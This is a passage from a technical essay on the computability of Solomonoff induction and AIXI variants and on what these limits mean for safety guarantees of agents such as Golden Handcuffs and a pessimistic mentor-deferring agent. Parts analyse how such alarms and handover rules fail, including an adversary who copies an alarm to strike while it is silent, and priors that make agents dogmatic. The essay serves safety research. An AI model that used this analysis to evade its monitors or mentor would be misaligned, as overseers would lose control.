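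Carnap replied that a learning method need only handle laws of finite span, in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. Putnam's example of a pattern outside that class was a sequence that is red at the prime-numbered positions. According to Sterkenburg, Carnap thought no physicist would seriously consider such a law, while Putnam thought existing scientific methods could establish it. Putnam proposed testing hypotheses in the order people suggest them and predicting with the first one that fits the data. This works for any computable pattern that somebody suggests, but the method can't generate hypotheses itself, and Sterkenburg concludes that it has the same problem as Carnap's. A designer must either leave out some computable patterns or accept a method that isn't a program.

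### Sums that only grow

The theory that Solomonoff began in 1964, and the mathematician Leonid Levin later made rigorous, keeps all the patterns and gives up as little computability as possible. Putnam's recipe needs a predictor that always answers, but many programs print a few symbols and then compute forever without printing another. No algorithm can sort these programs from the rest, for the same reason that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop (the halting problem). Solomonoff and Levin therefore include them all. The universal prior's weight for a string x, written M(x), is the sum of 2^(−length) over every program whose output begins with x.

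Leike and Hutter (2015) describe in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* how a computer can approach this number from below. It runs all the programs in parallel, starting new ones as it goes, and adds 2^(−program length) to a running total whenever one prints x. The total never falls, and it converges to M(x). A function that can be approximated this way is called lower semicomputable. No similar procedure approaches M(x) from above, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print x at the next step or never.

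Predictions lose this one-sided access because the probability that x continues with a 1 is M(x1)/M(x), and both the numerator and the denominator are still growing while the computer works. For example, suppose an agent is considering whether to press a button, and only four programs, with lengths of 1 to 4 bits, can reproduce its history. Each program prints the history and then immediately prints what will follow if the agent presses the button, either "dry" or "flood". The programs take very different times to do this.

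| Steps of computation | Program that has just printed | Its forecast | Total weight so far | Estimated probability of a flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 bits | flood | 1/16 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 bits | dry | 3/16 | 1/3 |
| 10,000 | 2 bits | dry | 7/16 | 1/7 |
| 10^12 | 1 bit | flood | 15/16 | 3/5 |

The total weight only rises, but the estimate in the last column falls twice and then jumps. Someone who stops the computer after a million steps gets an estimate of 1/7. That would be the right answer if the 1-bit program were never going to print, but if it were going to print "dry", the right answer would be 1/15. Nothing in the computation up to that point distinguishes these cases from the one in the table.

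A function is limit computable if some program produces a series of estimates that converge to its value, as the estimates in the last column do. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which can give a preliminary answer whenever the user stops it. If it has run long enough, the answer is close to the truth, but the user doesn't know how long is enough. No fixed schedule of waiting solves this, because the longest time an n-bit program can run before it prints grows faster than any function of n that a computer can calculate.

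Leike and Hutter prove that no method, however clever, can approach the predictions from below. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a simpler proof that adds some waiting to Putnam's recipe. If such a method existed, a program could write 1s until the method confirmed that the predicted probability of another 1 was above one half. This would have to happen, because the sequence of all 1s is computable and Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable sequence. The program would then write a 0, go back to writing 1s until the method confirmed the same thing again, write another 0, and continue forever. The resulting sequence would be computable, but the predictor would favour a 1 every time a 0 came and so never learn the sequence, which contradicts Solomonoff's theorem.

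Sterkenburg also shows that moving further up the computability hierarchy does not help. If designers accept every limit-computable predictor as a legitimate method and look for the best one, Putnam's argument applies again, with a solution to the halting problem as an extra input, and it applies in the same way at every higher level.

### The arithmetical hierarchy

Logicians grade incomputable problems by how much impossible help a computer would need in order to solve them. The basic form of help is a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers at once whether a given program will ever stop. The lowest levels of this grading, the arithmetical hierarchy, are the ones that matter here:

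- Δ1 contains the questions that an ordinary program can answer and then stop.
- Σ1 contains those where a program can confirm a "yes" but may run forever if the answer is "no". An example is whether a program ever stops. In Π1 the roles of "yes" and "no" are reversed.
- Δ2 contains those where a program may change its answer a finite number of times before it settles. A computer with a halting oracle can answer them outright. This is the level of limit computability.
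- Π2 contains questions such as whether a program will go on printing forever. Each new symbol is evidence for "yes", but the evidence is never complete, and in general even a series of guesses need not settle.

Δ3 and Δ4 need stronger oracles, which answer the halting problem for machines that already have an oracle. Leike and Hutter point out that limit computability is the highest level that an ordinary computer can approach. They grade a number such as M(x) by how hard it is to tell whether the number exceeds a given fraction.

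*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) applies the same grading to exact agents, which always take a best action, and to ε-optimal agents, whose expected reward is always less than ε below the best possible.

| Object | Exact | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Universal prior, M(x) | Σ1, not Δ1 | |
| Its conditional predictions, M(x1)/M(x) | Δ2, not Σ1 or Π1 | |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | at most Δ3, not Δ1 | Δ2 |
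| AIXI with an infinite horizon, original formula | at most Δ4, not Δ2 | at most Δ3, not Δ2 |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, revised formula | at most Δ3, not Δ1 | Δ2 |
| Agent that knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | at most Δ2 | Δ1 |

The two "not Δ2" entries hold for particular reference machines. The last row shows that most of the difficulty comes from not knowing the environment. If the environment is known and computable, an ordinary program can plan to within any ε of optimal.

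### Ties, and worlds that end

AIXI is incomputable, for a reason much like Putnam's. If a program could compute it, another program could run a copy of that program and serve as the agent's environment. This environment would give a reward of 0 as long as the agent did what the copy does, and 1 forever after the agent first did something else. The agent would learn to expect almost no reward from its own policy. But the environment is computable, so it has a fixed prior weight w, and the expected value of departing from the policy under the mixture is always at least w. Once the agent expected less than w from following its policy, departing would be better than the supposedly optimal policy, which is a contradiction.

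This argument rules out a program that outputs AIXI's action and halts. Leike and Hutter identify two further difficulties that could prevent a program from even converging to that action.

Ties are one obstacle to computing AIXI's choices. When two actions are exactly equally good, AIXI may take either. But a computer that has only estimates of their values cannot tell that they are equal, and its estimates may keep changing which action ranks higher, so its choice never settles. A rule such as "in a tie, press left" doesn't help, because the computer would first have to establish that there is a tie. An ε-optimal agent avoids the problem. A computer with a halting oracle could calculate each action's value to within ε/2 and take the action with the highest estimate, and an ordinary computer can compute in the limit anything that a computer with a halting oracle can compute. Leike and Hutter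 add that ε may shrink towards 0 over the agent's life at any computable rate, so the agent gives up little value.

The other difficulty comes from programs that stop printing. A mixture that contains them assigns some probability to the next percept never arriving, as if the world had ended. The original formula for an infinite horizon counts a reward only in futures that go on forever, and whether a program goes on forever is a Π2 question. The formula also leads to odd behaviour. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while the other gives a reward of 0.01 and the world continues with no further reward. An agent that follows the original formula chooses the second action.

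Leike and Hutter's revised formula weights each reward by the probability that the world lasts long enough for the agent to receive it. Since they assume that rewards are never negative, looking further ahead never lowers the total, and a computer can again approach the sum from below. This gives a limit-computable, ε-optimal agent with an infinite horizon. In their companion paper, they also construct a limit-computable version of BayesExp, an agent that adds deliberate exploration to AIXI, so the method does not depend on AIXI's planning rule.

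Their proof that AIXI is not limit computable covers only the original infinite-horizon formula, with suitably chosen reference machines. In that setting, even an ε-optimal agent is not limit computable. If the agent has a finite lifetime or uses the revised formula, their bounds show that the exact version is not computable but is in Δ3. Whether it is limit computable remains unsettled.

Accepting a small loss does not make AIXI computable either. In another of their constructions, one action gives a reward of 1/2 from then on. The other gives a reward of 1 from then on if a certain program halts, and otherwise the world ends. If the reference machine gives this environment enough weight, every policy within 1/9 of the optimum must solve the halting problem.

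### An alarm built from unfinished sums

Golden Handcuffs' handover rule compares V with −1, so it depends on conditional predictions like those in the flood example. Suppose L is 3, a flood gives a reward of −3 forever, and staying dry gives a reward of 1 forever. If p is the probability of a flood, then V = 1 − 4p, and the mentor should take over when p is at least 1/2. After a million steps of computation, p appears to be 1/7 and V appears to be 3/7, so the optimizing policy presses the button. The correct values are 3/5 and −1.4, so the mentor should have taken over.

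Limit computability helps little here. With a small margin around −1 to handle the equivalent of a tie, the machine would eventually settle on a safe decision. But the agent has to act at some finite time, and it has no way to determine whether the decision has settled by then.

Overestimating p wastes some of the mentor's time, but underestimating it floods the building. A builder therefore needs an upper bound on the probability of disaster, or equivalently a lower bound on V, and convergence alone doesn't provide one.

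The machine can compute a crude upper bound by assuming that every program that has not yet printed will forecast a flood. In the example, this gives 1, then 13/15, then 3/5. The bound is never below the true probability, and the mentor takes over at every stage. If the 1-bit program never prints, the true probability is 1/7, but the bound stays at 3/5 however long the machine computes, so the agent will never press a button that it ought to press.

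Under the full universal prior, this bound is useless. Programs that never print anything make up a fixed share of the total weight, and the machine can never rule them all out. If that share is 1%, and the programs that reproduce the agent's whole history have a combined weight of 2^(−1000), the bound on the probability of disaster stays within about 10^(−299) of 1, so the agent would defer to its mentor at every step from then on.

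A bound that is both safe and useful must exclude most of the silent programs. A designer can exclude them only by assumption, for instance by leaving out worlds that take too long to compute. The guarantee then covers only disasters that the remaining worlds can represent. Cohen and Hutter accepted this kind of limit on time and memory for their pessimistic agent.

Putnam's recipe also applies to the finished alarm. Suppose the alarm is a program that goes off when its probability of an accident exceeds one half. Then there is a computable world in which accidents happen at exactly the steps where the alarm stays silent. The program for this world is only slightly longer than the alarm, so the world is not negligible under a simplicity prior. For most hazards such a world is far-fetched, because weather and machinery do not depend on the alarm's output. It is less far-fetched when the hazard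 comes from people or other software agents, who could run a copy of the alarm and wait until it is silent.

### Whether an incomputable ideal can guide anyone

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability could be "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Leike and Hutter require such ideals to be limit computable, because a model of a perfect agent that was not would be "useless to guide practical research". AIXI with the original infinite-horizon formula fails this test, but the ε-optimal agent with the revised formula passes. They conclude that this is the limit-computable perfect agent they were looking for.

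Sterkenburg (2026) argues that limit computability is not enough. Anyone who uses a limit-computable predictor has to decide when to stop computing and use the current estimate. If a program makes that decision, the predictor and its stopping rule together form a program, which by Putnam's argument is not universal. If no program can make it, the predictor cannot be used in practice. He also asks why, if computability doesn't matter, anyone should prefer Solomonoff's construction, which includes programs that stop producing output, to a plain mixture over all computable probability distributions, which is also universal and incomputable.

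Defenders of the theory had an answer to part of this objection before Sterkenburg wrote. They can limit the number of computation steps, which produces a method that can be run and that approaches the original definition as the limit grows. In this respect Solomonoff's predictor resembles the norms of ideal rationality in philosophy, which no human reasoner can satisfy but which some philosophers use as a standard to approximate. Sterkenburg grants that larger limits give better approximations in a clear sense.

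He objects that this sense is too weak to be useful. For any existing predictor, he can choose a reference machine and a step limit under which it counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's. A defender can avoid this by fixing the reference machine in advance, but must then justify that choice, and universality doesn't justify it because every reference machine gives a universal predictor. The theory also doesn't show which of two approximations is better after a given amount of computing. Sterkenburg thinks this leaves only the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, and that researchers would do better to study what their learning methods assume and when those assumptions are appropriate.

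This seems right as a criticism of universality as a goal for real predictors, and Wyeth partly concedes it in his caution about applying statements about AIXI to real systems. The forum post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* raises the more practical question of whether an AI that approximates Solomonoff induction would do as well as any other agent people could build. Putnam's argument and the hierarchy don't answer this question, because they concern what happens over unlimited time and in the worst case.

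A safety proof can give more specific guidance than "include many hypotheses." The proof for Golden Handcuffs uses universality only to ensure that the mixture contains the doomsday worlds. A designer who gives up universality could add those worlds by hand, one for each pairing of an ordinary model with a short trigger program. The resulting agent would need its own theorem, and the designer would have to decide how long to let each trigger program run.

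## Versions with a time limit and what they cost

A fixed limit on running time removes the problem of programs that never produce output, because a computer can run every program up to the limit and ignore those that have not produced any. Hutter proposed this remedy in the same year as AIXI. His *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) describes an agent, now known as AIXItl, that runs every program of up to l bits for at most t computing steps in each cycle and follows the best one.

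### How AIXItl chooses a program

Hutter considers the obvious approach, which is to keep AIXI's formula and restrict its mixture to short, fast models of the environment. He finds this version useless in practice because it still searches all possible futures. In chess, it could only be guaranteed to beat players that also search exhaustively, and such players are very weak when given a reasonable amount of time.

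AIXItl compares whole agents instead. A candidate is any program p that reads the history and outputs an action, by whatever method, together with a rating w of how much reward it expects to collect from then on. A bad program could give itself an enormous rating, so Hutter admits only programs with a proof that, in every possible history,

w ≤ V(p),

where V(p) is the expected future reward of p under the universal mixture. Nobody can compute V(p) exactly, but a computer can approach it from below because rewards are never negative. Programs with provably honest ratings therefore exist, and their ratings can come as close to the best possible value as one likes.

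The agent works as follows:

1. Before the first cycle, it writes out every string of a fixed length P, checks which strings are proofs that some program never overrates itself, and keeps those programs.
2. It discards any program longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program for up to t steps. A program that has not answered by then gets a rating of 0.
4. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest rating.

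Hutter proves that AIXItl's rating is always at least as high as that of any program that fits the limits and has a short enough proof. Each cycle takes on the order of t · 2^l computation steps, since there are about 2^l programs to run.

With l = 100 bits and t = 10^6 steps, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 programs, so a cycle takes about 1.3 × 10^36 steps. A machine that performs 10^21 steps a second would need about 40 million years to choose one action, and each additional bit in l would double that time.

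The setup takes even longer, about P² · 2^P steps. Hutter expects proofs to be much longer than the programs they are about. If P is 1,000 bits, the setup takes about 10^307 steps. He concludes that a direct implementation is possible at most for toy environments, and that removing the factor 2^l without losing universality "will almost certainly be a very difficult task".

Even if running time didn't matter, AIXItl would miss some good agents. A program may act well but take too long to justify a high rating, or it may never rate itself too highly but have no short proof of this. Control can also pass from one program to another partway through a plan, which Hutter compares to taking over someone else's game of chess.

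Control passing between programs also affects safety. A candidate program that gives up some expected reward to avoid a rare disaster has a lower V(p), so a less cautious program with a higher proven rating can displace it. A safety device would therefore have to be part of the rule that chooses among the candidates, because a device inside one candidate gives no protection when another is chosen.

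The ratings don't provide the lower bound on V that Golden Handcuffs needs for its handover rule. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) points out that AIXItl requires rewards that are never negative. Designers could meet this requirement by adding a constant to every reward. The more serious obstacle is that Hutter's V(p) isn't divided by the total weight of all programs that fit the history. This doesn't affect which candidate ranks first, but the handover rule compares V with a fixed number. For that comparison, the agent needs an upper bound on the total weight, which a computer can approach only from below.

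### Priors that penalise slow programs

AIXItl cuts programs off at a deadline. A speed prior keeps them all but gives less weight to slow ones. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first such prior in 2002, and Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced a variant that gives a string x the weight

S(x) = Σ 2^(−length) / time,

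where the sum runs over all programs that print x and "time" is the number of steps each one takes. A program that takes a thousand times as long loses about as much weight as one that is ten bits longer.

The four programs from the flood example show the effect. Suppose each takes the number of steps given here to print the history and its forecast.

| Program | Time | Forecast | Share under the universal prior | Share under the speed prior |
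|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 10 | flood | 7% | 83% |
| 3 bits | 100 | dry | 13% | 17% |
| 2 bits | 10,000 | dry | 27% | 0.3% |
| 1 bit | 10^12 | flood | 53% | 1 in 15 billion |

The probability of a flood is 60% under the universal prior and 83% under the speed prior. The speed prior also makes it possible to tell when a machine has computed enough. After running every program for 10,000 steps, the machine has output from programs with a combined universal weight of 7/16. The programs that have printed nothing can have a combined weight of at most 9/16, and the speed prior divides this by more than 10,000. Whatever they print later, the probability of a flood under the speed prior must therefore lie between 82.4% and 83.2%. An alarm based on a speed prior would have an upper bound on the probability of disaster, which the universal prior can't provide.

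Filan and colleagues were the first to prove how well speed priors predict and how long they take to compute. In their results, n is the length of the string, and "polynomial time" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

| | Schmidhuber's prior | The 2016 variant |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a program (up to a constant factor) | 2^(−2 · length) / time | 2^(−length) / time |
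| Errors on a non-random sequence computable in polynomial time | of order log n | of order log n |
| Extra errors on a random source whose probabilities take polynomial time to estimate | no useful bound known | at most of order √(n log n) |
| Time to compute for any string | at most exponential, not polynomial | at most doubly exponential, not polynomial |
| Time to compute along a non-random sequence computable in polynomial time | polynomial | at most exponential |

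The last two rows come from an algorithm that works in phases. In phase k, it runs each program of up to k bits for a total of 2^(k − length) steps, so each phase takes roughly twice as many steps as the one before. With Schmidhuber's prior, the weight still missing after k phases is at most 2^(−k), and about 2n phases are enough for a good approximation for a string of n bits. With the variant, the bound on the missing weight shrinks only like 2/(k + 1), because so many long programs could finish quickly, and the algorithm needs about 2^n phases. For a string of 20 bits, Schmidhuber's prior takes roughly 10^14 steps, while the variant takes a number of steps with more than 300,000 digits.

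A better algorithm might be much faster than this, but it can't run in polynomial time on every string. If it did, Putnam's recipe would also run in polynomial time, and its output would contradict the proof that the predictor makes few errors on sequences computable in polynomial time.

Neither prior is both fast and broadly reliable. Schmidhuber's is quick on easy sequences but has no useful guarantee for noisy data, which any agent with a camera receives. The variant can learn noisy sources but takes far too long. Filan and colleagues contrast both with an approach that Vladimir Vovk published in 1989. In Vovk's approach, the designer fixes in advance how much time and how many bits of program a hypothesis may use. The resulting mixture runs in polynomial time, but its guarantee doesn't extend beyond those limits.

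### Strong predictors have to be long

Putnam's recipe also limits how simple a powerful predictor can be. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked whether a short program could learn to predict every computable sequence that can be described in n bits or fewer. He allowed the program unlimited time and data, and counted a sequence as learned if the program eventually stopped making errors.

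A predictor that can learn every sequence with a description of up to n bits must itself be about n bits long, up to a constant. If it were much shorter, Putnam's recipe would produce a sequence that it fails to learn but whose description is shorter than n bits.

Predictors only slightly longer than n bits exist. Legg's construction contains the number of programs up to n bits long that print forever. No algorithm can calculate this number for every n, so somebody would have to supply it.

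Only sequences that are extremely slow to compute require a long predictor. Legg shows that one fixed, short program can learn every sequence whose nth symbol, from some point on, appears within 2^n steps. To predict the next symbol after n symbols, it runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. After fifty symbols, this takes about 5 × 10^30 steps, or 160 years on the machine from the AIXItl example.

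A time limit on the world therefore allows a simple predictor, provided it can run for much longer than the world does. If both must be fast, the problem returns, because Legg's proof also works for measures of complexity that include running time.

Legg then adds an argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. If a formal system contained a proof that some predictor can learn every sequence up to complexity n, a short program could search all proofs until it found this one and then print the predictor. The program would need to contain only the rules of the formal system and the number n, and n takes about log n bits to write down. For large n, the program would therefore describe the predictor in far fewer than the n bits that any such predictor requires, which is a contradiction. So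 no such proof exists once n is large enough, and Legg estimates that the threshold is around 1,000 bits.

He concludes that beyond some point the development of very general prediction algorithms must be mainly experimental, and he extends both results to agents that learn from rewards. Safety proofs are still possible for programs that can run. For example, a proof can establish that a particular program never overrates itself. But beyond the threshold, no proof can establish that a runnable agent will learn everything up to a given complexity. The universal prior provides a premise of this kind for the ideal agents, and a safety argument for a real agent would have to do without it.

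### Dangers that take too long to recognise

The pessimistic agent from 2020 already limits the time and memory its world-models may use, and its guarantee covers an event E only if checking for E takes even less time. The proof needs a copy of the true world, altered so that E triggers a bad outcome. This copy checks for E at every step, and all the checks together must fit within its time limit. If a model may take time of order t² for its first t steps, each check may take time of order t, about enough to read the history once.

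Cohen and Hutter show, as a special case, that if a program can quickly determine which actions the mentor would never take, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will almost certainly never take them either. This condition is easy to meet when the mentor is a simple control program, but much harder when the mentor is a person who rules out an action only after a week's thought.

Limiting the models does not make the agent fast. If the agent needs to include a twin with a weight of 2^(−100) among the models it considers, there may be as many as 2^100 models at least as probable, the same factor as in the AIXItl example. The agent then has to find the policy whose worst case across all of them is best. Cohen and Hutter concede that their agent is tractable only when the class of models is very simple.

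The guarantee doesn't cover events that no sufficiently fast program can recognise. Suppose the agent makes a new compound, and only a very long simulation could show that it is poisonous. The theorem then doesn't cover the event "the agent has made a poison". It does cover "somebody has reported an illness", but that may happen a month later. By then every available action leads to the report, so the mentor takes over just before it arrives and the theorem still holds. The agent has some reason to avoid making the poison, because the twin world gives no reward after the report. But it gives normal rewards during the month before, and an agent that heavily discounts the future may make the poison anyway.

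An event can be hard to bring about but easy to recognise. Hutter discusses messages encrypted with RSA, which anyone who can factor a certain large number can break. AIXI would need very little experience to decrypt them, because a short program can search for the factors and AIXI has unlimited computing power. AIXItl could not do the same with any practical amount of setup time. But checking a proposed answer takes a single multiplication, so the event "the agent has printed the factors" poses no difficulty for the theorem.

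A more basic gap is that the proof doesn't apply, even to events that are easy to recognise, if the true environment takes longer to compute than the limit allows. Hutter gives strategic opponents and the chemistry of biomolecules as examples of environments that are difficult to calculate, and both could plausibly cause serious accidents. An agent surrounded by computers larger than its own is also unlikely to have a fast, exact model of its world.

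With a speed prior, this loss of protection is gradual. Suppose that in the flood example only the slow 1-bit program forecasts a flood. The universal prior gives the flood a probability of 53%, and the speed prior gives it 1 in 15 billion. With L = 3, Golden Handcuffs would call its mentor under the universal prior but press the button under the speed prior. To make it call the mentor under the speed prior, the designers would have to raise L to about 30 billion, and the bound on the mentor's total working time grows in proportion to L.

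### Efficient theory or learned heuristics

Researchers disagree about when the theory should account for computational limits. Vanessa Kosoy, who leads the learning-theoretic agenda, wants them built in from the start. She regards time limits on arbitrary programs as a poor solution because the resulting agents are usually computable but still intractable, like AIXItl. She is looking for a new language for describing worlds, expressive enough for reality but structured so that an agent can plan efficiently in any world the language describes.

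Efficient planning is already possible in worlds with few enough states to list. But 100 objects with ten states each have 10^100 joint states, so the language has to use the world's division into parts. In one of Kosoy's candidate languages, a description can combine parts that don't interact and processes that run on different timescales. The time needed to find the best policy then grows only polynomially with the description's length.

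For the safety proofs to apply, such a language would have to describe disasters as well as ordinary worlds. Cohen and Hutter point out that their theorem holds for any class of models that also contains the booby-trapped twin of each model. A single twin takes little computation. If the world has 1,000 states and a ten-state machine can recognise the event, the twin needs about 10,000 states. But there are about 10^43 ways to build a ten-state machine if each step has four possible combinations of action and percept, so an efficient agent would have to guard against all these events without checking them one by one. Kosoy's programme would also have to provide a guarantee that holds when the true world is not in the class, and she has developed a separate theory for this problem.

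AIXI Labs considers worst-case tractability too restrictive a requirement and relies on learned heuristics. There is a good argument for this, since an algorithm that is too slow on the hardest problems may be fast on the ones that occur in practice. Schmidhuber's prior, for example, provably takes polynomial time on easy sequences. Cohen and Hutter expressed a similar hope in 2020, writing of better heuristics for Bayesian reasoning that the "rising tide will lift this boat".

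A heuristic that predicts well on average may drop the hypotheses that keep the agent safe, because they have very little weight and almost never affect a forecast. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal this. A million independent trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about three in a million, but the pessimistic agent may need to consider world-models with a weight of 10^(−32). AIXI Labs would have to start with worlds small enough to compute the exact answer, check whether the heuristic keeps these hypotheses there, and then give a reason to expect the same in larger worlds.

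Those tests would also have to include opponents. Worst-case analysis is probably too strict for most natural hazards, but an attacker with a copy of the heuristic can search for cases where it fails, so Kosoy's demand for a proof is much easier to justify when there are attackers.

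## How the choice of prior changes the guarantees

Every safety proof for a universal agent requires that the true world, the mentor, or a program that recognises a catastrophe have a short description. The length of a description depends on the language, which is set by the reference machine, so the same agent built on different machines has different guarantees. The choice of machine does little harm to a predictor in the long run, but it can ruin an agent's performance.

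### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two universal machines. Some program for U, of length c, interprets programs written for V. Anyone who has V's shortest program for an object x can put this interpreter in front of it and run the result on U, so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The constant c is the same for every x. An interpreter in the other direction gives the matching inequality, and the two inequalities together are called the invariance theorem.

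Suppose c is 100 bits in both directions. The weight of a hypothesis can then differ between the machines by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30. Over an endless sequence this hardly matters for prediction, because moving to the worse machine adds at most 100 bits to the bound on the mixture's total excess loss. Over a million symbols, that is at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per symbol.

The same bound, which allows 100 bits of extra loss, is useless over fifty binary symbols, because a forecaster who gives every symbol a probability of one half loses only 50 bits.

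The effect on an irreversible decision can be worse. Suppose an agent has two hypotheses about what a button does, "dry" and "flood". Their programs are equally long on U, but the flood program is 100 bits longer on V. The agent initially gives "flood" a probability of 1/2 on U and about 10^(−30) on V. If each observation favoured "flood" by two to one, the agent on V would need a hundred observations to reach even odds, but it may be able to press the button only once.

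Samuel Rathmanner and Hutter argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences. Sterkenburg points out that this depends on whether the machines or the sequence is fixed first. For any two fixed machines, the complexities per symbol converge as the sequence grows, but for any fixed sequence, there are machines that give complexities differing by any amount. An agent that has to act now has a fixed, finite history, so a bad enough machine can make it predict anything.

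Agreement on a natural reference machine would solve this. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter called identifying such machines the most important open problem in the field and probably the hardest. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find them by letting universal machines simulate one another at random, with probabilities that depend on the lengths of the interpreters. He looked for a stable distribution over the machines, but none exists.

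### Priors that paralyse AIXI

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI has no invariance theorem by constructing universal priors under which AIXI behaves absurdly.

Their dogmatic prior starts from any computable policy π, such as "do nothing". It gives half of the weight to an environment ν that copies the predictions of an ordinary universal mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν pays a reward of 0 forever. The ordinary mixture gets a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number:

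ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ.

This is still a universal prior, because every computable environment has some weight. ν has 1/(1 + ε) of the total weight and ξ has ε/(1 + ε). These shares never change while the agent follows π, because ν and ξ make the same predictions.

With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a departure from π has value 0 in ν and at most 1 under the ordinary mixture ξ, so its overall value is at most ε/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.01, this bound is just under 0.01. If π is the policy of doing nothing, an agent that expects 0.02 from following it will therefore do nothing, even if acting would earn the full reward of 1 under ξ. The agent will also never find out that its belief in ν is false, because the only evidence against ν comes from departing from π.

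A small change of machine is enough to make the agent dogmatic. Running ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine takes about −log₂ ε extra bits, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. With 100 extra bits, ε can be about 10^(−30), and such a machine can make the agent keep to any policy π whose expected reward exceeds that. An interpreter that runs the dogmatic machine's programs on an ordinary machine has to include a description of π, but this is very short if π is "do nothing". Requiring short interpreters in both directions between the chosen machine and some standard machine would therefore not exclude this dogma, and somebody would still have to choose the standard machine.

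A second construction, the indifference prior, works for an agent that lives for m steps. The altered machine uses the first m bits of each program to scramble the agent's actions. The mixture weights every possible scrambling equally, so AIXI expects the same consequences from every action and has no reason to prefer any of them. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because it has no program of m bits or fewer.

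These constructions also undermine the theorems that AIXI is optimal. Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward across all environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the top score if its own prior and the measure's prior are based on the same universal Turing machine. But an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum when the measure uses a different machine, and with some machines an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

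Pareto optimality does not depend on the machine, but every policy is Pareto optimal, however bad. A policy is Pareto optimal if no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If a rival does better than a given policy somewhere, the two must choose different actions at some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the policy's action and 0 forever for any other. The rival does worse in that environment, so it doesn't dominate the policy.

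AIXI's underlying problem is that it explores only when its prior makes exploration look worthwhile. BayesExp, which explores deliberately, overcomes a bad prior in the long run, in the sense that its value, averaged over time, approaches the best available. To do so, it must take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. Without outside help, exploration can correct a bad prior only by exposing the agent to the disasters that safe designs are meant to prevent. BayesExp can also meet its standard by falling into a trap, where the best available value may be close to zero. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) includes a proof that any asymptotically optimal agent will eventually be incapacitated.

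### When fear of novelty is the safety device

The dogmatic environment and the doomsday worlds in Golden Handcuffs both copy an ordinary world until some trigger, then punish the agent forever. The dogmatic prior puts half its weight on one such environment, whose trigger is any departure from π. Golden Handcuffs spreads small weights over a huge number of them, each with its own trigger. The reference machine sets these weights, and so determines what the agent will avoid.

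Suppose the designers set L to a million, just enough to cover a certain catastrophe on their machine. On another machine, the program that recognises this catastrophe is 100 bits longer. Because each extra bit doubles the required L, they would need an L of about 10^36 there. The safety theorem holds on both machines, but with L at a million it covers this catastrophe only on the first. Lengthening the description of the true world by 100 bits would matter far less.

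The choice of prior affects the 2020 pessimistic agent through its caution parameter β, which the designers have to set according to the prior weight of the true world. They can't know that weight, and switching to a different universal Turing machine can shrink it by a factor of 10^30, so they can't tell whether their β is high enough.

A bad reference machine can also make an agent too cautious to be useful. Mentors offer some protection, because a mentor who departs from π and then receives an ordinary reward disproves the dogma. Golden Handcuffs schedules mentor rollouts whatever the prior, which helps explain why its regret bound can hold on every reference machine.

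But rollouts cannot disprove the dogmatic belief that every action the mentor would never take will be punished. If the mentor is a program, some computable environment works this way. An agent that gave this environment a probability of one half would take only actions the mentor might take, unless it expected very low reward from them. It could satisfy both the regret bound and the safety theorem without ever improving on its mentor. It would also get a perfect score on a test that counts only accidents.

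### Length relative to what the learner already has

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests placing all prior scientific knowledge before the data, so that the sequence is never short. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) turns a similar idea into a theorem.

They begin with a learning problem that data cannot settle. A function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range, and the learner has seen that it maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, divided equally among the 19 possible values at 0. Most people would guess that the value at 0 is 0, but the function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taken modulo 19, fits just as well and gives 9. Experience with earlier functions does not help, because generalising from them to this one is the same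 kind of problem. The learner needs a bias that does not come from the data.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose biasing the prior towards accessible information. They attach to the reference machine a store q of all the information the learner already holds, and measure the length of programs that can read from q. Without q, a program that prints *Hamlet* has to contain the text. A machine with internet access needs only a short download command. If q contains interpreters for several programming languages, a hypothesis written in any of them grows only by the length of a pointer to its interpreter, so the choice between those languages hardly matters.

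Let M^q be the universal prior on this machine, and let p be the code of a rival predictor. On any data x,

loss of M^q − loss of p ≤ I^q(p : x) + constant.

Here I^q(p : x) is the information that p holds about the data x beyond what is in q, measured by how many bits shorter the description of x becomes when the learner has p as well as q. The constant depends only on the underlying machine, and the designers can choose a machine that keeps it small.

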